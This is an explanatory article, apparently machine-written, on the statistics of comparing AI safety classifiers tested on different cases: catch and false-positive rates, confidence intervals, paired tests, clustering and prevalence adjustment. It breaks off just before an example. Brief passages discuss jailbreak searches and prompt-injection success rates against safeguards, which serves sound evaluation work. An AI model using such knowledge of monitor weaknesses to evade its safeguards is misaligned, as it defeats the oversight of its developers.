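# Comparing safety classifiers that faced different test cases: metrics and adjustments

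## What the metrics count and how challenges can differ

A safety classifier is a model or rule that labels an AI system's inputs, outputs or whole exchanges as harmful or harmless, and may block what it labels harmful. Developers, who also call these classifiers guardrails, filters or monitors, use them with chatbots and software agents, for instance to stop requests for help with a bioweapon or a computer break-in. They also publish figures on how well the classifiers work. The two most common are the catch rate, which is the share of harmful cases that a classifier flags, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Both rates depend on the test cases as well as the classifier, which makes published figures hard to compare.

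Two results from September 2026 illustrate the problem. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) presents a guardrail that caught 363 of 369 harmful cases (98.4%) in a test set from its intended domain. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the company's flagship model, describes a test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Astra and its safeguards together refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio had marked for refusal. COGNIT-Guard's figure is more than 15 points higher, but this doesn't show that it is the better classifier, because the two systems faced different cases and the tests defined a catch differently. SecureBio's test also counts "soft" refusals, where a jury of models judges that the response does not really answer the request.

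Rankings within a single test are more reliable. On the same 369 harmful cases, a conventional machine-learning classifier caught 96.2% and a model with no training for the task caught 84.6%, so COGNIT-Guard did best of the three, at least on that test set.

### The four outcomes

Every test case is either harmful or harmless, and the classifier either flags it or lets it through. That gives four possible outcomes. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, work through an example with 1,000 cases, which looks like this if 100 of the cases are harmful:

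| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 (true positives, TP) | 20 (false negatives, FN) | 100 |
| Harmless | 90 (false positives, FP) | 810 (true negatives, TN) | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The basic metrics are ratios of these counts:

- Catch rate (also recall, sensitivity or true-positive rate): TP / (TP + FN) = 80/100 = 80%.
- Miss rate (false-negative rate): FN / (TP + FN) = 20/100 = 20%. It is always 100% minus the catch rate.
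- False-positive rate: FP / (FP + TN) = 90/900 = 10%.
- Flag rate, the share of all traffic that the classifier flags, rightly or wrongly: 170/1,000 = 17%.
- Precision, the share of flagged cases that are harmful: TP / (TP + FP) = 80/170 = 47%.

The denominators are the thing to watch. The catch rate divides by harmful cases only and the false-positive rate by harmless cases only, so neither changes merely because the testers add more cases of the other kind. Precision divides by the flagged cases, which come from both rows. In the example the classifier wrongly flags just one harmless case in ten, and still more than half of its alarms are false, because there are nine harmless cases for every harmful one. Write $\pi$ for the prevalence (the share of harmful cases), $c$ for the catch rate and $f$ for the false-positive rate. Then

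$$\text{flag rate} = \pi c + (1-\pi) f, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\pi c}{\pi c + (1-\pi) f}.$$

With $\pi = 0.1$ the flag rate is 0.08 + 0.09 = 0.17, and the precision is 0.08/0.17.

Accuracy, the share of all cases that get the right label, is 89% here. A rule that never flags anything would score higher, at 90%, because it would be right about all 900 harmless cases. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) warns against relying on accuracy alone because many correct labels on harmless records can hide a lot of missed risk. Many papers instead report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and catch rate. It equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which is 0.59 in the example. F1 leaves out the true negatives, but it still changes with prevalence because precision does.

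Papers do not always use these names, and their percentages can have unexpected denominators. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) cites a refusal rate of 0.38% on production traffic for an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). This is a flag rate, because it counts both justified and mistaken refusals and divides them by all traffic. If harmful requests are rare, the false-positive rate can't be much above 0.38%, though it could be lower.

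*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) reports a "bypass rate", the fraction of unsafe episodes in which the guardrail never intervenes, and a "hazard success rate", which is typically lower because an agent that receives a dangerous instruction may fail to carry it out. Only the bypass rate is a miss rate. The hazard success rate also depends on how competent the agent is, so it can be low even when the guardrail is weak.

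### Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

Many classifiers compute a score for each case and flag the case if the score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful cases and flags more harmless ones. Suppose the classifier in the table above produced its results at a middle threshold, and that two other settings gave the following (the high and low rows are invented for illustration):

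| Threshold | Harmful cases flagged, of 100 | Harmless cases flagged, of 900 | Catch rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 18 | 60% | 2% |
| Middle | 80 | 90 | 80% | 10% |
| Low | 95 | 270 | 95% | 30% |

Each row is one operating point, the pair of catch rate and false-positive rate that a threshold produces. Plotting the catch rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the classifier flags nothing, to the top right, where it flags everything. If a classifier's scores carry no information about harm, its curve follows the diagonal between those corners, while a good classifier's curve bends towards the top left.

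The area under the curve (AUC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Joining the points in the table with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.92. AUC measures how well the scores separate the two kinds of case over all thresholds. A deployed classifier uses only one threshold, and two classifiers with the same AUC can treat users very differently.

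A catch rate without its false-positive rate is therefore half a result. SecureBio's test shows why. Astra's safeguarded configuration refused 82.9% of the requests marked for refusal and 4.7% of the benign ones. The figures for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, were 66.2% and 1%. Astra caught more and also blocked more harmless requests. A single ROC curve could pass through both points, so the figures on their own do not establish whether Astra's safeguards tell harmful from harmless any better, or are simply stricter. (OpenAI's safeguards have several layers and no single dial, so the curve is only a way of thinking about them.)

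Anthropic wrote that it had chosen "a wider safety margin" for its model Claude Fable 5.1 because of the model's increased cyber capabilities, and that its classifiers would therefore keep blocking some benign uses.

A published operating point applies only to the version of the system it was measured on, because an update can shift it even when the threshold stays fixed. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines this problem in probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The paper compares a probe's false-positive rate on the same harmless cases before and after the underlying model is updated, and counts the probe as damaged if the rate at least doubles or falls to half or less.

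### Ways in which challenges can be unequal

Here, a challenge is one case that tests the classifier, either a harmful case it should catch or a harmless case it should pass. The case may be a prompt, an answer or a long episode with an agent. *TRACE* (2026), for example, scores guardrails separately on the prompt, the model's reasoning trace and its final response, so each guardrail gets three miss rates. "Challenge rate" has no settled meaning in statistics. A higher challenge rate for one classifier than another could mean several things, which distort the metrics in different ways.

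The simplest difference between challenges is the number of cases. COGNIT-Guard's false-positive rate of 0.42% comes from one flagged case among 238 harmless ones, and a second would have doubled it. Challenges also differ in the share of cases that are harmful. That share was 61% in COGNIT-Guard's test set of 607 cases, compared with 10% in the worked example. The higher share partly explains COGNIT-Guard's precision of 99.7%.

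Difficulty is harder to see from a results table. OpenAI assembled a fixed set of jailbreak prompts by instructing attacker models to break its past GPT models. GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol refused fewer of these prompts than Astra did, which OpenAI says is expected because the prompts were meant to jailbreak earlier models. A test built from one system's weaknesses is harder for that system than for a new one. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used to generate training data. This reduces the concern that Astra had learned to recognise its attackers' style, but Astra still has the advantage that the prompts weren't designed to break it. OpenAI also warns that error rates on its deliberately difficult benchmarks are not representative of average production traffic.

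Attackers may get more than one try at the same goal. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, measured prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads in order to redirect it. The estimated attack success rate against Astra was 8.5% over 15 attempts per scenario. A success rate for one attempt would measure something different, even with the same attacks and model.

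The effort put into finding test cases can vary even when the number of cases is the same. OpenAI estimates that one measured portion of its automated search for jailbreaks used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an A100, a data-centre chip. The searchers also had access to the model's chain of thought and internal safeguard policies, which outside attackers cannot see. Results from such a search are not directly comparable with results from volunteers typing prompts for an afternoon.

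Finally, testers may check only some of the outcomes. A labelled test set gives counts for all four cells of the outcome table, but in live use reviewers may look only at the cases the classifier flagged. In the worked example, they would review the 170 flagged cases and find the 90 false alarms, but they would not find the 20 misses among the 830 unflagged cases.

Testing classifiers on the same cases makes a comparison fair, but only for those cases. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* gives F1 scores for several classifiers on two test sets. On OpenAI's own moderation set from 2022, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, a model built for classifying content, scored 82.9% and the general-purpose gpt-5-thinking scored 79.8%. On ToxicChat, gpt-5-thinking scored higher, with 81.0% to gpt-oss-safeguard-120b's 79.3%. Which classifier is better depends on which set is more like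 the traffic one cares about.

### Estimates, estimands and the two-part condition

Statisticians have a word for what that last question is after. The estimand is the exact quantity, in a defined population, that a measured rate is meant to estimate. For a catch rate, let $D$ be the population of cases, $S(x)$ the score of case $x$ and $t$ the threshold. The estimand is

$$c(D,t) = P_{x \sim D}\big(S(x) \ge t \mid x \text{ is harmful}\big),$$

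and the measured TP / (TP + FN) is an estimate of it. If $D$ changes, the estimand can change while the classifier stays exactly as it was.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, base their account of red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) on this distinction. They examine the attack success rate, which in the studies they discuss is usually the share of harmful goals that a human or model judge counts as achieved. They define its estimand by the criterion for a successful attack, the distribution of goals, and the conditions under which attackers work, including their resources and information. The argument also applies to catch rates with little change.

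They give two conditions that are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, is that it makes sense to compare the estimands as evidence for the claim at issue. The second, measurement validity, is that the measured rates are valid measurements of those estimands.

Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate a failure of coherence with an imaginary medical trial, in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% on standard care. If the researchers had instead compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on standard care, the comparison would have favored the new treatment regardless of its effect, because everyone alive after three years was also alive after two. Enrolling more patients would only make the estimate of the wrong difference more precise. No reasonable medical study would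 do this, they write, but they find the equivalent in published work on jailbreaks, including a comparison of the best of 392 responses with a single response.

Validity can fail even when the estimands match. Chouldechova and colleagues took a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts and checked the ten on political activities against OpenAI's usage policy. They found one prompt where complying would clearly violate the policy, seven that were borderline, and two that were clearly fine. A high success rate on those ten prompts is poor evidence that a model is unsafe. Errors by the judge can also undermine validity.

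Differences between challenges affect this condition in different ways. Fewer cases make the estimate noisier but don't change the estimand. A different share of harmful cases changes the estimands of precision and the flag rate, but not those of the catch rate and the false-positive rate, provided the harmful cases and the harmless cases are each of the same kind as before. Extra attempts or more determined attackers change what the catch rate refers to, so the comparison is no longer coherent. Unchecked outcomes are a problem of validity. Difficulty can affect either coherence or validity. If two testers had different populations in mind, the comparison is incoherent, but if they meant the same population and one collected unusually hard cases, that tester's measurement is invalid.

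The comparison between COGNIT-Guard and Astra's safeguards fails on coherence because their figures estimate different quantities. COGNIT-Guard's figure estimates the share of violations in its domain that it catches, while Astra's estimates the share of requests refused among those SecureBio thinks a model should refuse. More testing of the same kind would not make the two figures measure the same thing.

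*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) criticises this diagnosis as qualitative because it does not quantify the gap in the evidence or identify where more data would close it. Chouldechova and colleagues do derive how far a judge's errors shift an attack success rate, so the criticism is a little harsh, but it is fair for most of the other inequalities. The two-part condition can be used to recognise a bad comparison, but correcting one takes a separate calculation for each kind of inequality.

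## Different numbers of test cases

Suppose classifier A caught 48 of 50 harmful cases (96%) and classifier B caught 1,880 of 2,000 (94%). Assume for now that both sets are independent random draws from the same population, so that neither is harder than the other. The difference in size does not bias the comparison. If a classifier's true catch rate is $c$, the expected share of catches is $c$ whether there are 50 cases or 2,000. What changes is how far a single result is likely to fall from $c$. The typical size of that gap is the standard error,

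$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of cases. For a true catch rate of 94% it is 3.4 percentage points with 50 cases and 0.5 points with 2,000. Halving it takes four times as many cases.

A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that should capture the true rate in 95% of many repeated tests. The Wilson method gives an interval of about 86.5% to 98.9% for A and about 92.9% to 95.0% for B. Newcombe's method, which combines the two Wilson intervals, gives an interval for the difference that runs from A being 7.5 points worse to A being 5.1 points better. A's higher score is therefore very weak evidence that it is the better classifier.

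Classifiers tested on few cases also tend to land at the top or bottom of a ranking. If ten classifiers all had a true catch rate of 94% and each faced its own 50 cases, the chance that at least one would score 96% or higher is more than 99%.

### Which interval to use

The Wald interval, which most textbooks use, is the observed rate $\hat p$ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal curve. For A it gives 90.6% to 101.4%, but a rate can't exceed 100%. If A had caught all 50 cases, the estimated standard error would be zero and the interval would shrink to the single point 100%.

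The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It keeps every candidate value of the true rate that would make the observed result unsurprising, and it works out the standard error at the candidate value instead of at $\hat p$. For $k$ catches in $n$ cases, the two ends of the interval are

$$\frac{k + z^2/2 \pm z\sqrt{k(n-k)/n + z^2/4}}{n + z^2}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

It also works on published results. For COGNIT-Guard's single false alarm among 238 harmless cases, the Wilson interval runs from about 0.1% to 2.3%.

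Researchers disagree about how much the choice matters. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends standard errors based on the central limit theorem for language-model evaluations in general, and asks developers to print them next to each score along with the number of questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) replies that intervals based on these standard errors are too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. Its simulations used test sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, with true success rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

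That shortfall is an average over all possible true rates, and it is largest near the extremes, where safety classifiers often work. Suppose a classifier with a true catch rate of 98% is tested on 50 harmful cases. It will catch all 50 in 36% of such tests, and the Wald interval will then be the single point 100%, which excludes the true rate. The "95%" Wald interval contains the true rate only about 64% of the time, compared with about 92% for the Wilson interval. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities and guarantees at least 95%, contains it about 98% of the time.

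The two positions are closer than they seem, because Miller's argument assumes a large number of questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept the central limit theorem for tests with thousands. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a size at which the theorem becomes safe to use because, they say, it depends on the context and the better methods are just as easy to use.

Sources agree less about the replacement, though the choice matters less. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson or a Bayesian interval, and consider Clopper-Pearson too wide. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends Wilson for yes-or-no outcomes. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) prefers the Agresti-Coull interval, which in effect adds about two catches and two misses to the data before applying the Wald formula.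 In its calculations, Wilson's coverage fell as low as 89%, for a sample of 11 and a true rate of 95%, while Agresti-Coull's never fell below 92.5%. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) describes Wilson as close to its nominal coverage with as few as three trials, which seems a little optimistic given that result. For a claim that a classifier is safe enough, an interval that is slightly too wide is better than one that is slightly too narrow, so Clopper-Pearson is a reasonable choice despite the criticism.

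The Bayesian method treats every catch rate as equally likely, then updates on the data. After $k$ catches and $m$ misses, the catch rate has a Beta distribution with parameters $1+k$ and $1+m$. This lets us calculate the probability that one classifier is better than another, which a confidence interval does not provide. For A and B, the probability that A has the higher catch rate is about 60%. Bowyer and colleagues use a similar method for F1, which is not a simple average of independent results, so the usual standard error doesn't apply.

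### Counting misses, and finding none

A missed 2 of 50 cases and B missed 120 of 2,000. Reporting only the misses would make B look 60 times worse, when it faced 40 times as many cases. A classifier with A's observed miss rate of 4% would be expected to miss 80 of 2,000 cases. If A's true miss rate were 6%, the same as B's observed rate, it would still miss two or fewer of 50 cases about 42% of the time.

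The same problem affects the claim that a classifier missed nothing. If its true miss rate is $m$, the probability of no misses in $n$ independent cases is $(1-m)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-m)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation, often called the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3.

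| Cases, with no misses | Exact 95% upper bound on the miss rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 0.14% |

A classifier with a few misses in a long test can therefore have a lower upper bound on its miss rate than one with no misses in a short test. Four misses in 2,000 cases give an upper bound of about 0.46%, compared with 5.8% for no misses in 50 cases.

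*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), for example, reports an upper limit of 13.9% on its automated evaluator's false-positive rate, after the evaluator let through none of the 20 components it should have rejected. The paper compares this limit with a tolerance of 20% that it had fixed in advance, and explicitly declines to conclude that the evaluator has no false positives. These bounds are one-sided. The upper end of a two-sided Wilson interval, which *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) uses, would be closer to 3.8/n for the same data.

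A clean result, meaning one with no failures, is weaker evidence when the tester is worried about rarer failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* applies the bound to harmful model outputs, where the arithmetic is the same as for misses. If the true failure rate were 1%, 299 prompts would be enough to make a clean result less than 5% likely. At a true rate of 0.1%, a test of 520 prompts would still come back clean 59% of the time. That clean result would multiply the odds that the rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by 0.77, which is hardly any evidence for the lower rate.

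A reported 0% is even less informative when the number of cases is missing. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that without a denominator or a rounding rule, the figure doesn't establish that there were zero events. Nine misses in 2,000 cases, or 0.45%, would also round to 0%.

Comparing two classifiers takes many more cases than bounding the miss rate of one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates that a tester needs about 3,679 prompts per system to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, if each system is tested on a separate sample.

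### Running both classifiers on the same cases

Testing both classifiers on the same cases can reduce that number considerably. Suppose A and B now face the same 1,000 harmful cases, with these results:

| | B catches | B misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catches | 880 | 40 | 920 |
| A misses | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

A's catch rate is 92% and B's is 90%. If an analyst treats these as two separate samples, the standard error of the difference is 1.28 points, so A's 2-point lead is only 1.6 standard errors. Two equally good classifiers would show a gap at least that large by chance about 12% of the time.

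McNemar's test uses the pairing. The 880 cases that both caught and the 60 that both missed contain no information about which classifier is better, so the test looks only at the 60 cases on which they disagree. If the classifiers were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour A as B. With $b$ cases that only A caught and $c$ that only B caught, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}} = \frac{40-20}{\sqrt{60}} \approx 2.6,$$

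and chance would produce a gap this large only about 1% of the time. The interval for A's lead is 0.5 to 3.5 points, where the separate-samples calculation gives −0.5 to 4.5.

Pairing helps because the two classifiers tend to struggle with the same cases. The variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance, and the separate-samples formula leaves out the covariance. If the classifiers made unrelated errors, pairing would gain nothing. In this example, separate samples would need about 2,700 cases per classifier to be equally precise. Miller calls the improvement "free" because it requires no extra testing. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared 40 pairs of results on a public language-model leaderboard and found that the paired test needed fewer questions, by a median factor of 2.15.

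Kotawala uses a stricter criterion than McNemar's test. The test set must be large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the observed size, which requires a lead of about 2.8 standard errors. The example falls slightly short and would need about 1,170 cases. On the leaderboard, 11 of the 40 comparisons fell short, including every one with a gap of 2 points or less.

McNemar's test has several versions. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses the plain formula (in squared form). *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses exact binomial probabilities when there are fewer than 25 disagreements, and otherwise a continuity correction, which makes the test slightly more cautious. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 questions, all versions had false-alarm rates close to the intended 5%, but the exact and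 corrected ones detected real differences slightly less often (76% vs. 79% of the time). The choice rarely matters unless the result is borderline.

Having the results case by case does matter. COGNIT-Guard missed 6 of its 369 harmful cases and the conventional classifier missed 14, but these totals do not show how many misses the two had in common. If COGNIT-Guard's 6 were all among the other's 14, the exact test gives a p-value of 0.008, which is strong evidence of a real difference, but the p-value rises to 0.12, which is not strong evidence, if they had no misses in common.

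*Semalith v1.4* (2026), which presents a small safety classifier, ran into the same difficulty. It marks several of its McNemar comparisons with the much larger Llama-Guard-3-8B as pending because the larger model's case-by-case predictions were not ready. For other test sets, it argues that gaps of 70 to 91 points in catch rate are conclusive from the totals alone. This is right for any test of reasonable size, because with a gap of 70 points, $b-c$ is $0.7n$ and $b+c$ can't exceed $n$, so $z^2$ is at least $0.49n$ whatever the overlap.

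*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) publishes the counts of disagreements. On one test set, its classifier Mamba-GPU was right on 554 cases that WildGuard, an existing guard model, got wrong, and WildGuard was right on 83 that Mamba-GPU got wrong. These counts include all correct labels, so if a test set contains harmless cases, they combine harmful cases caught with harmless cases correctly passed. Running the test once on the harmful cases and once on the harmless ones compares catch rates separately from false-positive rates.

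### Cases that are not independent

All of these formulas assume independent cases, and safety test sets often violate this. Suppose a tester writes ten harmful prompts and has a language model produce 100 paraphrases of each. A classifier that recognises one version will probably recognise most of the others, so the thousand results contain much less information than a thousand separate prompts would. Statisticians call each family of related cases a cluster, and measure the similarity of results within it by the intra-cluster correlation $\rho$. It is 0 if results in the same cluster are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they are always identical. With clusters of equal size $m$, the design effect and the effective sample size are

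$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\text{DEFF}}.$$

For the thousand paraphrases:

| Intra-cluster correlation | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 10.9 | 92 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 20 |
| 1 | 100 | 10 |

Adding more paraphrases would not help much, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of original prompts divided by $\rho$, which is 100 when $\rho$ is 0.1.

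*Intent Laundering* (2026) found this kind of duplication in AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts. Over 45% of the prompts were near-identical to others in the set. At a looser threshold for similarity, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of a same-sized sample of school mathematics problems. If the prompts fell into 100 groups and a classifier always treated the members of a group alike, the zero-miss bound would be about 3%, rather than the 0.57% for 520 independent cases.

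Repeated runs on the same prompt also form a cluster. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* discusses the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported harmful responses on 4 of 328 prompts after sampling five responses to each. The 1,640 responses are therefore not independent cases. The card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so readers can estimate a rate per prompt but not per response.

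*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of error. Prediction noise comes from a model giving different answers to the same test case, and data noise comes from the choice of test cases. Averaging over repeated runs reduces only prediction noise. A conventional classifier that gives the same score every time has no prediction noise, so repeating its test adds nothing. Repetition can help with a language model that writes out its reasoning before it decides, but the tester still needs new cases to reduce data noise.

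The size of the correction varies a lot. On a reading-comprehension test with several questions per passage, Miller found that allowing for clusters roughly tripled the standard error, equivalent to losing about nine-tenths of the questions. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which studies how models play games, used a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole clusters at random from the data and recalculates the result. This made its intervals a median of 4.1 times wider. In *CuRSE-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for image generators, averaging within clusters barely changed the main finding, even though the 10,709 prompts were derived from only 1,452 underlying harms.

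For a paired comparison, the relevant correlation is that of the differences between the two classifiers, because anything that affects both equally cancels out. Even a tiny correlation can matter if the clusters are large. Kotawala treated the 14 subjects in a general-knowledge test of 12,032 questions as clusters. For one pair of models the correlation was only 0.036, but with about 859 questions per subject the design effect was 31.5, and the number of questions needed rose from 432 to 13,621. The results also depend on how the clusters are defined. Of nine comparisons between neighbouring models, six were inconclusive with subjects as clusters, five with each subject split in half, and all nine with questions grouped by difficulty.

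The design effect is an approximation. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* warns against putting $n_{\text{eff}}$ into the Clopper-Pearson formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials, and recommends modelling the clusters directly. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that, with small samples, even the cluster-adjusted standard errors that Miller recommends gave intervals that were too narrow. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster had the right coverage. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) also argue for explicit statistical models of benchmark results in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards agency NIST. With only ten original prompts, though, any model has very little data for estimating how much prompts differ, so writing more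 prompts is the better remedy.

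## Different shares of harmful cases

A larger test reduces the effect of chance, but not the effect of a difference in the share of harmful cases. If half of 100,000 test cases are harmful, a classifier with a catch rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% catches 45,000 harmful cases and wrongly flags 500 harmless ones, so 98.9% of its alarms are right. If only 100 of the 100,000 cases are harmful, the same classifier catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 999 harmless ones, so 8.3% of its alarms are right.

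Both figures follow from the first section's formula for precision, $\pi c/(\pi c + (1-\pi) f)$, where $\pi$ is the prevalence, $c$ the catch rate and $f$ the false-positive rate. Dividing the true positives, $\pi c$, by the false positives, $(1-\pi) f$, gives the odds that an alarm is right:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{c}{f}.$$

The factor $\pi/(1-\pi)$ depends only on the test set. The factor $c/f$, the likelihood ratio, depends on the classifier and its threshold, and is 90 in this example. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper about tools that predict violent crime, uses this equation to calculate how accurate a tool must be. At a prevalence of 1%, at least half of the alarms will be correct only if the likelihood ratio is at least 99, so the classifier above is just below this threshold. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the ratio must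 be at least 999, so a classifier with a 90% catch rate needs a false-positive rate of about 0.09% or lower.

Changing the share of harmful cases multiplies the odds that a flagged case is harmful by the same factor for every classifier, so it changes their precision but not their order by precision. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests language models as citation checkers, makes this point about its own ranking. It estimates that if 2% of citations were bad, 24 of every 25 citations that GPT-5.1 flagged would be false alarms. A ranking by F1, however, can change with the share of harmful cases.

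### Which metrics change with prevalence

The table follows the same classifier through four sets of 100,000 cases.

| Prevalence | Harmful cases caught | Harmless cases flagged | Precision | F1 | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 of 50,000 | 500 of 50,000 | 98.9% | 0.94 | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| 10% | 9,000 of 10,000 | 900 of 90,000 | 90.9% | 0.90 | 98.1% | 94.5% |
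| 1% | 900 of 1,000 | 990 of 99,000 | 47.6% | 0.62 | 98.9% | 94.5% |
| 0.1% | 90 of 100 | 999 of 99,900 | 8.3% | 0.15 | 99.0% | 94.5% |

Precision and F1 fall as harmful cases become rarer, while accuracy rises. Accuracy is the average of the catch rate (90%) and the share of harmless cases that pass (99%), weighted by how common each kind of case is, so it moves towards 99%. Balanced accuracy gives the two rates equal weight whatever the mix of cases, so it does not change.

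Changing the share of harmful cases can also change average precision without changing AUC, the area under the ROC curve, although both metrics summarise all thresholds. Average precision is a classifier's precision averaged over the catch rates it reaches as its threshold falls. Baygin and colleagues compared the two metrics on artificial scores for 100 positive and 100 negative cases. They then repeated every negative score 99 times, which cut the prevalence from 50% to 1% and changed nothing else. AUC was 0.866 both times, but average precision fell from 0.884 to 0.354. The lower figure is still far above the 0.011 or so that a random ranking would score on the second set.

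Accuracy, precision, F1 and average precision therefore change with prevalence, while balanced accuracy, AUC, the catch rate and the false-positive rate do not. Macro F1, which averages the F1 for harmful cases with the F1 for harmless ones, also changes. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) examined macro F1 and several other popular metrics, and found that without adjustment, only macro recall and its close variants stay the same when prevalence changes. With two classes, macro recall is the same as balanced accuracy.

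All of this assumes that the mix of cases within the harmful group and within the harmless group stays the same, and only the proportions of the two groups change. If harder attacks make up more of the harmful cases, for example, the catch rate will change too.

It's easy to break this condition without noticing. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, tested 14 classifiers on 79,331 prompts. Most of the prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection with automatic toxicity scores, and counted as harmful if they scored above 0.5. When Harsh and colleagues raised this cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7, the harmful share of the whole benchmark fell from 90.6% to 24.4%, and the F1 of Alibaba's Qwen Guard fell from 0.82 to 0.49. The higher cut-off also left only the more toxic prompts in the harmful group, which raised the catch rate from 71% to 92%, so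 the fall in F1 doesn't reflect prevalence alone. Starting from the results at 0.5, the precision formula predicts an F1 of 0.89 for a harmful share of 90.6%, but the relabelled data gave 0.82.

### Recomputing precision at a reference prevalence

When the condition does hold, the adjustment is simple. Siblini, Frry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, choose a reference prevalence $\pi_0$ and reweight the false positives to the number one would expect at that prevalence:

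$$\text{calibrated precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + \dfrac{\pi(1-\pi_0)}{\pi_0(1-\pi)}\,FP}.$$

In the first section's example, a classifier caught 80 of 100 harmful cases and wrongly flagged 90 of 900 harmless ones, so its precision was 47%. For a reference prevalence of 1%, the weight is $(0.1 \times 0.99)/(0.01 \times 0.9) = 11$, so the 90 false positives count as 990 and precision drops to 80/1,070, or 7.5%. For a reference prevalence of 50%, the weight is 1/9, so the false positives count as 10 and precision rises to 88.9%. Putting calibrated precision and the unchanged catch rate into the F1 formula gives calibrated F1, which is 0.14 at 1% and 0.84 at 50%.

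The result is the same as putting $\pi_0$ into the precision formula, so anyone who knows a classifier's catch rate and false-positive rate can calculate it without access to the test cases. An older method removes cases at random until the test set has the desired prevalence, and averages the results over many repetitions. Siblini and colleagues compared the two methods on credit-card transactions, of which 0.17% were fraudulent, and got nearly identical values.

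Opitz's prevalence calibration gives all classes the same weight. It multiplies the counts for each true class by the total number of cases divided by the product of the number of classes and the size of that class. In the example, this factor is 1,000/(2 × 100) = 5 for harmful cases and 1,000/(2 × 900) = 0.56 for harmless ones, so the table becomes 400 true positives, 100 misses, 50 false positives and 450 true negatives. Precision is again 88.9%. Accuracy is 85%, which is the balanced accuracy of the original table. For two classes, Opitz's method is therefore the Siblini adjustment with the reference fixed at 50%. Some safety classifiers have a third label for controversial content, and using equal weights for them would mean assuming that a third of all traffic is controversial.

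### Choosing the reference

Calibration makes two figures comparable, but it doesn't settle which prevalence to compare them at, and the choice can decide the winner. Consider two invented classifiers:

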